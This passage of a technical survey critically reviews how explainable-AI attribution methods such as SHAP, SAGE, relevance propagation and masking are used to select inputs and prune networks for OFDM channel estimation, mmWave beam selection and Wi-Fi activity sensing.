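The relevant subcarriers in these experiments always include at least some pilots, so comparing them with the irrelevant ones largely tests the value of pilots. *REACH* (Ngorima, Helberg and Davel, 2026) provides the control these experiments lack. It studies a much larger convolutional network, with about 6.5 million weights, which takes 5,200 real numbers as input and refines a whole frame of 50 OFDM symbols at once.

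REACH uses gradients instead of a second network. It summarises the output by its total power and scores each input $x_i$ by

$$a_i = |x_i|\left|\frac{\partial \|\hat H\|^2}{\partial x_i}\right|,$$

where $\hat H$ is the estimated channel for the frame. This needs no knowledge of the true channel. However, an input that only rotates the phase of the estimate leaves $\|\hat H\|^2$ unchanged and scores zero, although a phase error of 90° would ruin every QPSK symbol.

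Ngorima and colleagues averaged the scores over 500 frames for each of six simulated channel models and kept the inputs that ranked in the top quarter for all six. This left 1,020 inputs, including all 400 at pilot positions. Among the data subcarriers, scores were lowest next to a pilot and highest midway between two pilots. That makes sense, because a subcarrier beside a pilot adds little to what the pilot already provides.

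They then trained a smaller version of the network on this selection and on others of the same size. The table gives the average change in estimation error and the number of bit errors at 20 dB, both relative to the REACH selection:

| Inputs kept | Estimation error | Bit errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1,020 at random | 2.67 dB higher | 1.40 times as many |
| All pilots, the rest at random | 0.96 dB higher | 1.15 times as many |
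| 1,020 with the largest magnitude | 8.45 dB higher | 6.17 times as many |
| 1,020 with the largest gradient | 0.24 dB lower | about the same |

Keeping the pilots and choosing the rest without scores closes almost two thirds of the gap between a random selection and REACH. Choosing the data positions by their scores adds the remaining 0.96 dB, a much smaller benefit than a comparison between relevant and irrelevant subcarriers would suggest. As with XAI-CHEST, these networks are newly trained, so the result shows which inputs are useful.

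Nguyen and Do (2025), in *Generative and Explainable AI for High-Dimensional Channel Estimation*, trained one network to generate channel estimates and another, the critic, to distinguish them from true channels. They found that the critic focused on the high-power part of the channel. This may be correct, but the fingerprinting maps showed that an explanation method can easily highlight strong signals regardless of what the network uses, and in REACH the strongest inputs were a worse choice than random ones.

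REACH also shows that fewer inputs are not generally better. Its network with all 5,200 values had an estimation error 3.07 dB lower than the one with only the selected fifth. The gains reported for XAI-CHEST may therefore depend more on its very small network and crude first estimate than on any general advantage of removing subcarriers.

### Pruning neurons as well as inputs

Two successors to XAI-CHEST use relevance scores to shrink the network itself. One of them, *X-REFINE* (Gizzini and Medjahdi, 2026), uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the magnitude of the output backwards through the network. Each neuron divides its share among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions. This scores hidden neurons as well as subcarriers, without training a second network.

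Gizzini and Medjahdi call subcarriers with negative scores harmful and remove them. This label is doubtful, because an input that reduces the output gets a negative score even if it makes the estimate more accurate. Suppose the true channel value is 1, and one input contributes 1.3 to the estimate while another contributes −0.3. The second input gets a negative score, but without it the estimate would be 30% too large.

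For STA-FNN with QPSK on the faster motorway channel, X-REFINE kept 22 subcarriers and reduced the number of operations by 35%, compared with 25% for XAI-CHEST, 18% for LIME and 8% for Deep SHAP. On the slower channel, it kept only the pilots and reduced operations by 62%, with 40 percentage points of that coming from using fewer inputs. Computing the scores takes little computation, but finding the best thresholds requires retraining the estimator for every combination of input threshold and pruning level.

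*X-RACE* (Gizzini and Medjahdi, 2026) extends the noise mask to an LSTM, which tracks the channel from symbol to symbol. The second network adds noise to the LSTM's memory as well as its inputs. With QPSK on the slower channel, the pruned network used five inputs and 37 of 52 hidden units, and needed 78.5% fewer operations. On the faster channel, it used 33 inputs and 42 hidden units, and needed 44.1% fewer operations. With 64QAM, the pilots were enough as inputs, but removing hidden units increased the bit error rate.

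X-RACE provides another case in which pilots don't stand out. At low Doppler with QPSK, pilots and data subcarriers both settled at a noise weight of about 0.5. When the channel changes slowly and the guesses at the data symbols are nearly always right, a data symbol is almost as useful as a pilot. With 64QAM, the pilots' weight fell to about 0.19 and the network tolerated more noise on the data subcarriers.

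Neither of these papers compares its choice of neurons with a random one. Ngorima and colleagues made this comparison for the filters in their convolutional network. They silenced the convolutional output of 160 of the 256 filters in each block, then briefly retrained the rest. The estimation error rose by 0.49 dB when they chose the filters by relevance, by 0.37 dB when they chose them at random, and by 0.18 dB when they kept those with the largest weights. The relevance scores had helped to select inputs, but they were no better than chance for selecting filters.

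## Beam selection: SHAP on received power measurements

Signals at 28 GHz weaken quickly with distance, so a millimetre-wave base station concentrates its power in a beam and has to find the direction that serves each user best. This often requires much less information than channel estimation, which has to recover amplitude and phase on every subcarrier. A neural network can choose the beam from a few power measurements, and researchers have used SHAP to decide which measurements it needs.

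In simulations, a network given 12 beam measurements chosen by SHAP does about as well as one given all 32. It is unclear whether choosing these measurements requires explaining the network, because a later method selected almost the same beams without using the network.

### Thirty-two measurements and 128 directions

A base station forms a beam by sending the same signal from many antennas with a different phase shift at each. With $N$ antennas half a wavelength apart, the beam for direction $\varphi$ has the weights

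$$w[n] = \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\,e^{j\pi n\sin\varphi}, \qquad n = 0, \dots, N-1.$$

The base station sends a known symbol $s$ on one beam after another, and the user's device reports the power it receives on each:

$$x_i = \left|\sqrt{P}\,h^H w_i\, s + z_i\right|^2,$$

where $P$ is the transmit power, $h$ the channel from the antennas to the user and $z_i$ the noise.

The most detailed study of SHAP for this task is *Digital Twin-Assisted Explainable AI for Robust Beam Prediction in mmWave MIMO Systems* (Khan, Abdallah and colleagues, 2025). The base station has 32 antennas and measures power on up to 32 "wide" beams, and the network uses these measurements to pick one of 128 "narrow" beams. The names are a little misleading, because standard codebooks of these two kinds use all the antennas and produce equally wide beams, but the larger one points them in four times as many directions. A single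 path halfway between two adjacent beams loses 3.9 dB compared with perfect aim when there are 32 beams, and about 0.2 dB when there are 128.

Trying every beam takes time. According to *Digital Twin-Assisted Fast Beam Alignment for mmWave MIMO Networks* (Saeed and Khokhar, 2026), 5G can sweep up to 64 beams in 5 milliseconds and repeats the sweep every 20 milliseconds by default. At 64 beams per 5 milliseconds, sweeping 128 beams takes 10 milliseconds, 32 beams takes 2.5, and 12 beams takes 0.94.

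The network's input is effectively a table with one row per user and one named column per beam, which is the kind of data SHAP handles best. A phase rotation of the received signal leaves $x_i$ unchanged, so the arbitrary split between $I$ and $Q$ doesn't arise. Computing exact Shapley values would still require evaluating $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) subsets of beams per user, so Khan and colleagues used Deep SHAP.

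### From SHAP values to a list of beams

Deep SHAP needs a background dataset to stand for missing measurements, and Khan and colleagues took 8,162 examples from the training data. For each test user, the method returns one score for every pair of measured beam and possible answer, or $32 \times 128 = 4{,}096$ scores. They averaged the absolute values over all $D$ users and all 128 answers:

$$\bar\psi_i = \frac{1}{128\,D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\sum_{q=1}^{128}\left|\psi^{d}_{i,q}\right|.$$

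They then ranked the beams by $\bar\psi_i$ and kept the highest-ranked ones until these made up a chosen share $\delta$ of the total. They trained a new network on the measurements from those beams alone, which took about three minutes for each number of beams.

Averaging over all users can rank a beam that matters a little to many users above one that matters a lot to a few. Suppose one beam has an average score of 1 for the 2% of users in a side street and 0 for everyone else. Its overall score is 0.02, so it ranks below a beam that scores 0.05 for every user. Dropping the lower-ranked beam could leave the side street with poor reception while hardly affecting overall accuracy. Khan and colleagues do not report accuracy by location.

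The ranking also depends on how much each measurement varies. For a linear model with weights $\beta_i$ and independent inputs, the Shapley value is $\beta_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i])$, so the average absolute score is

$$|\beta_i|\;\mathbb{E}\,\big|x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i]\big|.$$

A beam that points at a wall and delivers almost no power to any user therefore gets a low score unless its weight is very large. Neural networks are not linear, but this suggests that ranking beams by the average or spread of their received power might give much the same order as SHAP.

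Khan and colleagues found that the top beams were mostly the same for a convolutional network and a fully connected one. This is reassuring for an operator who wants to know which directions matter at a site, and it suggests that the ranking reflects the site more than either network.

### Twelve beams instead of 32

The fully connected network was more accurate, so they used it for the remaining experiments:

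| Beams measured | Share of total SHAP score | Best beam predicted first | Best beam in top two | Sweep time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 44% | 55% | 0.16 ms |
| 4 | 82% | 56% | 68% | 0.31 ms |
| 8 | 92% | 81% | 88% | 0.63 ms |
| 12 | 96% | 87% | 96% | 0.94 ms |
| 16 | not given | 90% | 98% | 1.25 ms |
| 24 | 99% | 87% | 97% | 1.88 ms |
| 32 | 100% | 88% | 93% | 2.50 ms |

Two beams account for 71% of the SHAP score, but a network that receives only those two finds the best beam less than half the time. Keeping only the beams that make up most of the SHAP score can therefore remove measurements the task needs. Khan and colleagues had to train and test the smaller networks to learn that 12 beams were enough. As with subcarriers, retraining shows which inputs are useful but not which ones the original network used.

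Accuracy doesn't rise steadily with the number of beams. Khan and colleagues trained on noise-free measurements and tested on noisy ones, and suggest that uninformative beams mostly add noise. This is plausible, since a network trained without noise may have learned to rely on very weak readings. Training with noise might have reduced the advantage of dropping the uninformative beams. Differences in accuracy of one to three percentage points may also come from chance in training.

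Using SHAP to keep 12 of 32 beams reduces the number of measurements by 62.5%. Khan and colleagues also report a saving of about 89% compared with trying all 128 beams, which matches 12 measurements plus a check of the network's top two predictions. Most of that saving doesn't depend on SHAP, because a network that uses all 32 measurements already shortens the sweep from 10 milliseconds to 2.5. Selecting 12 beams removes another 1.56 milliseconds. The network itself hardly shrinks, from 31,104 parameters to 29,824.

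To weigh accuracy against time, they use effective spectral efficiency, the data rate per unit of bandwidth after subtracting the time spent on finding the beam:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{T_{\text{frame}} - T_{\text{access}}}{T_{\text{frame}}}\,\log_2(1+\mathrm{SNR}).$$

In a 20-millisecond frame, for example, a sweep of 128 beams would leave half the time for data, 32 beams would leave 87.5%, and 12 would leave about 95%. With only eight beams, the network outperformed a reference that knows the channel perfectly, which is possible because the calculation counts 32 measurements as overhead for the reference. Choosing the wrong beam may also weaken the signal only slightly. If a user receives a single path exactly in the direction of one narrow beam, the neighbouring beam is only 0.9 dB weaker.

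The faster a user moves, the less time there is to measure beams. *Deep Learning for Fast and Reliable Initial Access*, a 2021 study of beam prediction, calculates that at 28 GHz the channel stays roughly constant for up to 7.7 milliseconds at walking speed, but for less than 0.43 milliseconds at 25 metres per second. Even 12 measurements would take twice as long as this shorter period. However, Khan and colleagues point out that the best direction usually changes much more slowly than the channel.

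### What the digital twin contributed

A digital twin is a simulated copy of a real place that an operator can use to generate training data without field measurements. Khan and colleagues modelled a 200 by 230 metre area of downtown Boston with ray tracing, which calculates how waves travel between buildings. Their twin had no trees, and they randomly shifted its buildings by 2 metres.

A network trained only on 57,144 examples from the twin did poorly at the target site. After further training on 30% of the site's 24,485 examples, about 7,300, it reached about 98% of the top-two accuracy of a network trained on all of them, using 12 measured beams. The reported 70% reduction in real-world data comes from this combination of twin and further training, not from SHAP.

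The "real" examples come from ray tracing, not from an actual street. They use the same model with its trees included and its buildings in their original positions, so the experiment tests whether a network can adapt from one simulation to a slightly different one. Khan and colleagues don't report results for a network trained from scratch on only the 7,300 site examples, which would show how much the twin added.

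Saeed and Khokhar tested similar networks at another simulated site, with a twin that left out some signal paths. The networks were again unreliable when trained only on the twin, finding the best beam roughly 60% to 76% of the time. Ensembles of decision trees reached about 96% with at most ten measured beams per region. The choice of model may therefore matter as much as how accurate the twin is.

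### Would a simpler ranking do as well?

Khan and colleagues compare their selection with one other learned method, "fixed beam selection", which needed 24 measurements to reach 87%. That method measures a fixed subset of the 128 narrow beams and uses a convolutional network, the type that had already done worse on this data. The two methods differ in the beams they measure, the network and the selection rule, so the comparison can't show what SHAP added. Khan and colleagues didn't try ranking the 32 sensing beams by average power, or choosing them at regular intervals or at random.

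In a follow-up, *Causal AI-Driven Secure mmWave Beam Alignment with Defensive Variational Autoencoders*, Khan, Abdallah and colleagues (2026) selected beams with DirectLiNGAM, an algorithm that fits linear relations between variables and tries to infer which ones influence which. It uses the power measurements and the index of the best beam, but no neural network. Twelve of the 13 beams it selected were also in SHAP's top 13, and both selections gave about 86% accuracy.

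The selected beams are 10 and 13 to 24. If the beams are numbered by angle, as is usual, nearly all of them cover a single sector. The simplest reading is that both methods found the part of the street where the users are. A table of average power would probably show the same thing. The causal interpretation is also doubtful, because the power on one beam doesn't cause the power on another; both depend on the same signal paths.

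Khan and colleagues emphasise that DirectLiNGAM is much faster than SHAP, taking 15 seconds for 4,000 examples instead of three and a half hours. They attribute the difference to repeated retraining, but Deep SHAP computes its ranking from one trained network, and only the later test of smaller networks requires retraining. The difference also matters less because an operator would run either method offline and only occasionally.

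Saeed and Khokhar call ranking beams by average gain "naive" because it tends to keep redundant beams that point in similar directions. The objection is reasonable, but they didn't test this ranking, and the beams selected using SHAP in Boston form a nearly contiguous block, which suggests that SHAP doesn't avoid neighbouring beams either. Their system first applies a simple power rule, keeping only beams that are among the three strongest for at least one user in a region. This reduces 96 beams to about 40, from which they make the final selection using SHAP.

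*Deep Learning for Fast and Reliable Initial Access* (2021) compared a simple baseline of evenly spaced beams with a search that adds one beam at a time, always the one that improves accuracy most. With a clear line of sight, the search helped when the network measured six beams or fewer out of 24. With seven evenly spaced beams, accuracy was already close to 100%. Without a line of sight, the search took about 30 hours and did not meaningfully improve accuracy. Users in that simulation surrounded the transmitter, which suits even spacing. In Boston, a fairer baseline would space the beams evenly within the sector where users are.

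### Explaining a prediction by its nearest neighbours

A SHAP ranking describes a whole site, so it gives little help with a single doubtful prediction. *Explainable and Robust Millimeter Wave Beam Alignment for AI-Native 6G Networks* (Khan, Abdallah and colleagues, January 2025) explains individual predictions with deep k-nearest neighbours, a method that finds training examples whose representations inside the network are similar to the input's.

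The method stores each layer's output for every training example. For a new user, it finds the ten training examples with the most similar output in each layer and looks up their best beams. With four layers, this gives 40 neighbours. If 34 of them have beam 57 as their best beam, the other six have a different one. The method makes the same count for held-out examples. If 30% of those have at least six neighbours with a different best beam, beam 57 gets a score of 0.3. The method predicts the beam with the highest score, and that score is the prediction's credibility. Low credibility means that the training data offer little support for the prediction.

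This explanation follows the decision closely because the neighbours determine the prediction. But the neighbours replace the network's usual output layer, so they may explain an answer the original network would not have given. They also don't show which power measurements made two users look alike. An engineer could plot the neighbours on a map and check whether they are in the same street as the new user. Khan and colleagues don't include such an example and concentrate on detecting manipulated inputs.

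The method is useful for that purpose. When measurements were altered to mislead the classifier, the ordinary network was wrong but more than 90% confident in over 80% of cases. The neighbour method usually assigned these measurements low credibility. Khan and colleagues report a fivefold improvement in robustness at a credibility threshold of 0.2, and the July study reports an 8.5-fold improvement, but neither paper defines the ratio precisely.

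The January paper also reports a 75% reduction in beam training, which comes from measuring 32 beams instead of 128. This reduction must be relative to the oversampled codebook, not the "classical DFT codebook-based solutions" named in the paper's conclusion, because the classical codebook in this experiment has only 32 beams. Any network that predicts the best of 128 beams from 32 measurements would achieve the same reduction, whether or not its predictions are explained. The study doesn't rank beams, either by SHAP or by a simpler method.

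### Lost phase and other sites

Power measurements discard the phase differences between beams. Suppose a user receives two equally strong paths, each exactly in the direction of one of two neighbouring sensing beams. Those two beams measure a power of 1 and the other 30 measure 0, regardless of the phase difference between the paths. But a narrow beam halfway between them delivers a power of 1.62 if the two contributions reinforce each other, and 0 if they cancel. Since the 32 measurements are the same in both cases, no network can determine from them whether that beam is the best choice or useless. SHAP only divides credit among the measurements it receives, so it can't show that the best choice depends on the missing phase.

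*Measurement-Driven Learning-Based Beam Selection for Hybrid Beamforming at 26.5 GHz* (2026) keeps the phase by feeding its model the complex channel responses of up to seven evenly spaced beams, from which the model predicts the SNR on all 51. SHAP on such a model would again have to treat the two parts of each complex number as one feature. Phase is also harder than power to measure reliably across a sweep. An uncorrected frequency offset of 1,000 Hz shifts it by 28° between one beam and the next.

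The ranking is specific to one base station. Beams 13 to 24 may be the right choice in this part of Boston because of the layout of its streets and buildings, and an identical antenna facing a different street could need others. Khan and colleagues describe their selection as site-specific and recommend updating it when the channel statistics change significantly, which they expect to happen only occasionally. They didn't test the Boston ranking at a second site, so they didn't measure how much accuracy an operator would lose by reusing it.

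## Wi-Fi sensing: which parts of the channel reveal a person's activity

A person who walks through a room changes how Wi-Fi signals travel between a router and a receiver, even if they aren't carrying a phone. Neural networks can learn to recognise these changes in the channel state information (CSI) and infer whether someone is sitting, running or falling. They often fail in a new room, so engineers want to know what the networks have learned.

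Two studies from 2026 examined which parts of the Wi-Fi channel reveal a person's activity. MatryMask, a masking method, identifies inputs that the neural networks clearly need. XAI2CSI attributes the networks' failures with new people to a reliance on amplitude, but much of its evidence has simpler explanations.

### How movement appears in the channel

Suppose that the walls and furniture contribute a constant $A$ to the channel on subcarrier $k$, and that a person reflects a weaker copy of the signal with strength $B$. The channel is then

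$$H_k(t) = A + B\,e^{-j2\pi f_k d(t)/c},$$

where $d(t)$ is the length of the reflected path, $f_k$ the subcarrier's frequency and $c$ the speed of light. At 5 GHz the wavelength is 6 cm, so the reflection turns through a full circle whenever its path grows by 6 cm. With $A = 0.7$ and $B = 0.3$, the amplitude swings between 1.0 and 0.4. If the path grows by one metre per second, this happens about 17 times a second.

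A real body produces many such reflections, because the arms, legs and torso move at different speeds. Neighbouring subcarriers fluctuate in almost the same way. If the reflected path is 3 metres longer than the direct one, the phase between the two paths differs by only 0.3° from one Wi-Fi 6 subcarrier to the next.

### Why many systems discard the phase

The phase of $H_k$ also contains information about movement, but the receiver adds errors that change with every packet. Portner, Gringoli and colleagues (2026), in *Same Signal, Different Story*, describe the reported phase in packet $n$ by a model of the form

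$$\hat\varphi_k[n] = \varphi_k[n] + \alpha_n k + \beta_n + \Phi_k.$$

The slope $\alpha_n$ comes mainly from small timing errors. At 20 million samples per second, an error of one sample tilts the phase by 5.6° per subcarrier, or about 290° across the band. The shift $\beta_n$ comes from the oscillators. With an uncorrected frequency offset of 100 Hz and 150 packets per second, the phase turns by 240° between packets, while the reflection in the example above turns by only 40°. The last term, $\Phi_k$, is a fixed distortion of the receiver.

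Antennas on the same receiver usually share an oscillator and a clock, so $\alpha_n$ and $\beta_n$ largely cancel in the phase difference between two antennas. Software can compute this difference by multiplying one antenna's value by the complex conjugate of the other's:

$$H_{1}\bar H_{2} = |H_1||H_2|\,e^{j(\varphi_1-\varphi_2)}.$$

The subtraction also removes any movement that shifts both phases equally. In *Scale What Counts, Mask What Matters*, Jiang, Yan and colleagues (2025) warn that such filtering can suppress slow movements and posture. They trained on 14 public datasets and used only amplitude, partly because some of the datasets don't include phase.

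### Gain control changes the amplitude

Amplitude can also change when nobody moves, because the receiver amplifies weak signals more than strong ones and can change this gain between packets. A 3 dB rise in gain raises the amplitude on every subcarrier by 41%.

To test how much automatic gain control matters, Portner and colleagues sent the same signal by cable to eight receivers and varied its strength in a known way. A laboratory radio without gain control followed the variation closely. Two ASUS routers showed occasional large jumps, and on the cheap ESP32 boards the gain changes looked like random noise.

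They then replaced the cable to the transmitter with antennas and recorded one person performing seven activities, and an empty room. The network was around 95% accurate for most receivers when it was trained and tested on data from the same device. When it was trained on data from the laboratory radio, its accuracy was below 60% on every other receiver and only 20% on one of the ESP32 boards, even though the inputs had been standardised for each receiver.

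Dividing each packet's CSI by its average amplitude over all $K$ subcarriers solved most of the problem:

$$\hat H^{N}_k = \frac{\hat H_k}{\frac1K\sum_i|\hat H_i|}.$$

Accuracy then exceeded 82% for every pair of receivers and 95% for most pairs. The division discards one number per packet. This loss can matter when a body blocks the direct path and weakens all subcarriers together. Accuracy on the laboratory radio fell slightly, probably for this reason.

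Correcting each receiver's fixed distortion across subcarriers did not notably improve activity recognition. Portner and colleagues conclude that the networks rely more on changes over time. They also found that one Intel card averages neighbouring subcarriers before reporting them, so a high attribution for one subcarrier on that card may partly reflect its neighbours.

### What a mask does to a signal

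A mask can damage a signal in ways that depend on whether it removes moments or frequencies. Take eight samples of a pure tone,

$$x[n] = e^{j2\pi mn/8}, \qquad n = 0,\dots,7.$$

Each sample has an energy of 1, and all the energy is at frequency $m$. Setting one sample to zero leaves a total energy of 7. Of this, $7^2/8 = 6.125$ is still at frequency $m$, and the other 0.875, one eighth of the remaining energy, is spread over the seven frequencies that were empty. A network that recognises running by its fast fluctuations might react to these new frequencies instead of the missing sample.

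Removing a frequency, by contrast, subtracts a wave of constant strength from the whole window, so every sample changes. If one of eight samples is 1 and the rest are 0, removing one frequency changes all eight by 1/8, so the seven zeros become non-zero.

Substituting measured values avoids some of this damage. *Analysis and Visualization of Deep Neural Networks in Device-Free Wi-Fi Indoor Localization* (2019) describes a network that locates a person from 120 CSI channels. The researchers drew relevance heat maps for two locations and replaced the channels of one location step by step with those of the other, in the order given by the map. The network still recognised the original location every time after ten replacements, but became less accurate after more. The mixed inputs are still unnatural, since nobody stands in two places at once, but each value comes from a real measurement. The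 2026 papers on MatryMask and XAI2CSI both report that they found no earlier work on explaining Wi-Fi sensing networks, although the localization study appeared seven years before them.

### Nested masks in MatryMask

Huang and McCann (2026), in *Feature Attribution for Human Sensing with Radio Signals*, introduced MatryMask, which they named after Russian nesting dolls. The method assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every channel and time step of a signal $X$. It keeps the original value where the mask $M$ is 1 and uses an altered version, $\mu(X)$, where the mask is 0:

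$$\Phi_M(X) = M\odot X + (1-M)\odot\mu(X).$$

An optimiser looks for a mask that changes the network's output as little as possible while keeping only a chosen share of the signal. The right share is hard to guess, because nobody can tell by eye how much of a CSI recording matters. MatryMask therefore uses six masks, with target shares that fall in equal steps from 80% to 20%. Each mask operates on the result of the one before:

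$$\Phi_n = M_n\odot\Phi_{n-1} + (1-M_n)\odot\mu(\Phi_{n-1}), \qquad \Phi_0 = X.$$

The final map is the product of all six masks. Huang and McCann want it to show degrees of importance, with the most important inputs marked by the most masks. A product can't do this if the masks contain only zeros and ones, because an input marked by five of the six masks scores zero, the same as an input marked by none. An average would give the first input 5/6. The product can still show degrees of importance if the optimised values stay well away from 0 and 1, which is possible because they all start at 0.5.

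For the altered version $\mu(X)$, MatryMask computes a Fourier transform of each channel over time, deletes the half of the frequencies with the largest amplitudes, and transforms the result back. It always keeps the constant component, which represents the static room. The transform runs over successive packets, so it removes rates of fluctuation, such as the 17 cycles per second in the earlier example, and not radio frequencies or subcarriers. This weakens Huang and McCann's justification for the method, which is that engineers design radio signals in the frequency domain. The choice is still sensible, because movement appears as fluctuation and the altered signal should resemble a room in which little is moving.

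The final map still scores moments and channels. If a channel contains a constant and one tone, deleting the strongest frequency leaves only the constant, so masking one of eight samples replaces that sample with the constant. This spreads the tone's energy to other frequencies, just as zeroing the sample does. Scoring frequencies would require a mask over frequencies, like the one that *Explain EEG-based End-to-end Deep Learning Models in the Frequency Domain* (2024) applies to recordings of brain activity. The frequency-selective class activation maps for radio fingerprinting serve a similar purpose. Such a map could show whether a sensing network uses the rapid fluctuations caused by a moving body or a slow drift of the receiver.

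### Three tasks and five measures

Huang and McCann tested MatryMask on three networks, each with a different public dataset. A convolutional network identified people, a recurrent network with attention located them, and a transformer recognised their activities.

The researchers compared MatryMask with eight other attribution methods by replacing the 20% of inputs that each method scored highest with the channel's average over time, then running the unchanged network. They measured the network's accuracy, its F1 score (which balances missed and false detections), its cross-entropy loss, and comprehensiveness, which is the fall in the predicted class's probability. They also measured sufficiency, which is the fall in that probability when only the top 20% of inputs remain, so lower is better.

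They also scored inputs at random, a control that many of the studies of radio networks lack. The table shows accuracy after the removal of the top 20%:

| Task | Random scores | Best other method | MatryMask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying people | 82.5% | 58.6% | 36.3% |
| Locating people | 98.5% | 77.3% | 69.1% |
| Recognising activities | 91.2% | 63.1% | 59.9% |

This is good evidence that the maps find inputs the networks need. Since the evaluation replaces inputs with an average, MatryMask doesn't benefit from being tested with the same frequency removal that produced its masks. The random control is a little too easy to beat, though, because random scores select scattered inputs whose neighbours contain nearly the same information, while a learned mask may select whole stretches. A stricter control would shift each learned mask to a different time, preserving its shape.

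The abstract reports improvements of "up to 38.1∼70.6%" over the second-best method for the three tasks. Both ends of that range come from identifying people, where accuracy after removal was 38.1% lower and comprehensiveness was 70.6% higher. For activity recognition, the same two measures improved by only about 5% and 10%, and the difference in accuracy was three percentage points, about as large as the variation between the five test rounds.

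MatryMask also did poorly on sufficiency for activity recognition. Keeping only its top 20% of inputs lowered the predicted probability by 0.123, hardly better than keeping a random 20%, which lowered it by 0.136. Huang and McCann suggest that activities depend on more than a fifth of the inputs, and MatryMask became the best method when they kept 60%. But integrated gradients kept the probability intact with only 20%, so a fifth can be enough. MatryMask seems better at finding inputs whose removal harms this network's predictions than at finding a small set that is enough by itself.

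In one example, replacing the highlighted parts of a recording lowered the probability of "fall" from 0.999 to 0.0000004. Huang and McCann take this as proof that the mask outlines the human-related pattern the network recognises. The test shows that the prediction depends on those parts, but they could also contain a change in gain during the fall. Checking against video whether the highlighted moments coincide with movement could settle this. *Exposing the CSI* (Cominelli, Gringoli and Restuccia, 2023) provides Wi-Fi recordings together with body positions reconstructed from synchronised video.

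The maps also show how the networks work only under familiar conditions. Huang and McCann shuffled the samples before splitting them into training and test sets, so the same people and rooms can appear in both.

### New people and new rooms in XAI2CSI

*XAI2CSI* (Guarino, Nascita and colleagues, 2026) used the recordings by Cominelli and colleagues to study what happens when conditions change. The data come from Wi-Fi 6 (802.11ax) routers and cover three people and three rooms (a laboratory, an office and a hall). Three receivers, each with four antennas, measured the channel 150 times a second. From these recordings, the study selected four activities (walking, running, jumping and sitting) and an empty room.

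The researchers trained a convolutional network on third-of-a-second windows of 50 packets, comparing amplitude, phase differences and a combination of the two. Accuracy was 88% to 98% when the training data included all the people, rooms and receiver positions in the comparison. It fell to at most 65% for one person absent from training and at most 28% for an office absent from training, where guessing would give 20%.

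The high figures are less impressive than they look. Each activity in a session is one continuous 80-second recording, and the researchers used the first 64 seconds for training and the last 16 for testing. The network could therefore recognise an activity partly from anything that stayed constant during the recording, such as the exact spot where the person sat. The rhythm of an activity is also hard to learn from a window of a third of a second, which usually contains less than one full walking step.

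The errors on the empty room suggest that differences between people don't fully explain the loss of accuracy. When person 2 was absent from training, the networks that used only amplitude or only phase differences often mistook the empty room from person 2's session for an activity. That recording was made in the same laboratory on the same day, with the routers in the same positions, so something other than the user must have changed.

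Cominelli and colleagues had found something similar with a different network, which was about as accurate on a different person as on the same person a few hours or a day later. The passage of time may therefore explain much of the decline that Guarino and colleagues attribute to "user-specific patterns". They could test their own network for this effect without new recordings, because the dataset contains three laboratory sessions with the same person.

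### SAGE divides up the loss

To explain the failures, Guarino and colleagues used SAGE, a method that Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, developed from Shapley values. SHAP divides a single output among the inputs. SAGE instead divides the amount by which the inputs reduce the network's average loss over a dataset. The value of a set $S$ of inputs is

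$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\varnothing, Y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_S(X_S), Y)\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the loss, $Y$ the correct answer, $f_\varnothing$ the network's average prediction and $f_S$ its prediction when it knows only the inputs in $S$. The SAGE score of an input is its Shapley value in this game. A positive score means that the input helps the network find the right answer, and the scores add up to the total reduction in loss.

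With five equally likely activities, the average prediction gives each a probability of 0.2, for a loss of $-\ln 0.2 = 1.61$. If the full input raises the correct activity's probability to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.11 and the scores add up to 1.50. If it lowers that probability to 0.05, the loss rises to 3.00 and the scores add up to −1.39.

Each window of the combined input has about 340,000 values, with four amplitudes and three phase differences for each of 994 subcarriers in each of 49 packets. Scoring every value separately against the 200 background windows would take about 68 million runs of the network for a single random ordering. Guarino and colleagues report scores for antennas, pairs of packets and bins of subcarriers, and presumably added and removed each group as a whole.

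### Negative scores that follow from the selection

Guarino and colleagues compared a network trained on all three people with one trained on only two. For each person left out, they formed one set of samples that both networks classified correctly and another that only the network trained on all three classified correctly.

On the second set, nearly all subcarriers had positive scores for the network trained on everyone and negative scores for the other network. Guarino and colleagues conclude that this other network misinterprets information across the whole frequency band. Much of the contrast in scores comes from how they chose the samples.

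A network that chooses the correct activity out of five must give it a probability above 0.2, apart from ties, so its loss is below 1.61. If the average prediction is 0.2 for each activity, its total score is therefore positive on every sample in the set. The other network was wrong on every sample, so it gave the correct activity a probability of at most 0.5, and often much lower. Its total was negative whenever that probability was below 0.2. Dividing these totals at random among the subcarriers would produce much the same picture. Similarly, in the SHAP defence for modulation classifiers, the totals alone were enough to pass two checks.

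The selection doesn't determine which antenna the errors are attributed to, so the antenna scores are more informative. For person 3, the amplitude at antenna 4 contributed most to the errors, although it was the least important amplitude for the network trained on everyone. Training several networks on the same two people would show whether this pattern recurs or arose by chance in one training run.

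Importance scores over time were higher for early and central packets than for the latest ones. The higher scores for early positions probably come from the network's structure and not from how people move, because consecutive windows overlap by half, so nearly every packet appears late in one window and early in the next. Guarino and colleagues instead interpret the scores as evidence that the network relies on stable motion patterns.

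The layer sizes suggest a cause. If the convolutions use no padding, which the paper doesn't specify, the last pooling step discards part of its input, so the last nine of the 49 packets can't influence the output. Changing only those packets and running the network again would test this.

### Credit shared among subcarriers

In correctly classified samples, importance was spread over most of the band. Guarino and colleagues conclude that successful classification relies on information from a wide range of frequencies. Correlated subcarriers could produce the same result because a network may rely a little on each of many similar subcarriers when one would be enough, as in channel estimation.

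Cominelli and colleagues found that increasing the bandwidth from 20 to 160 MHz improved accuracy only marginally for the same person in the same room. Their network used Doppler shifts, so the comparison is indirect, but a narrow part of the band seems to contain most of what activity recognition needs.

SAGE's scores for correlated inputs depend on how it fills in missing values. By definition, it should draw them from recordings that match the known inputs. Two perfectly correlated inputs then receive equal scores, even if the network uses only one of them. In practice, Covert and colleagues draw the missing values independently of the known ones, so an input that the network ignores receives a score of zero, but the network has to process unnatural combinations of inputs. Guarino and colleagues approximate the missing values with background samples from the training data, which probably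 has the same effect. For example, one bin of subcarriers may come from a recording of a person running and the next from a recording of an empty room. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that SAGE inherits this concern from Kernel SHAP and that global Shapley scores don't automatically show which inputs to keep.

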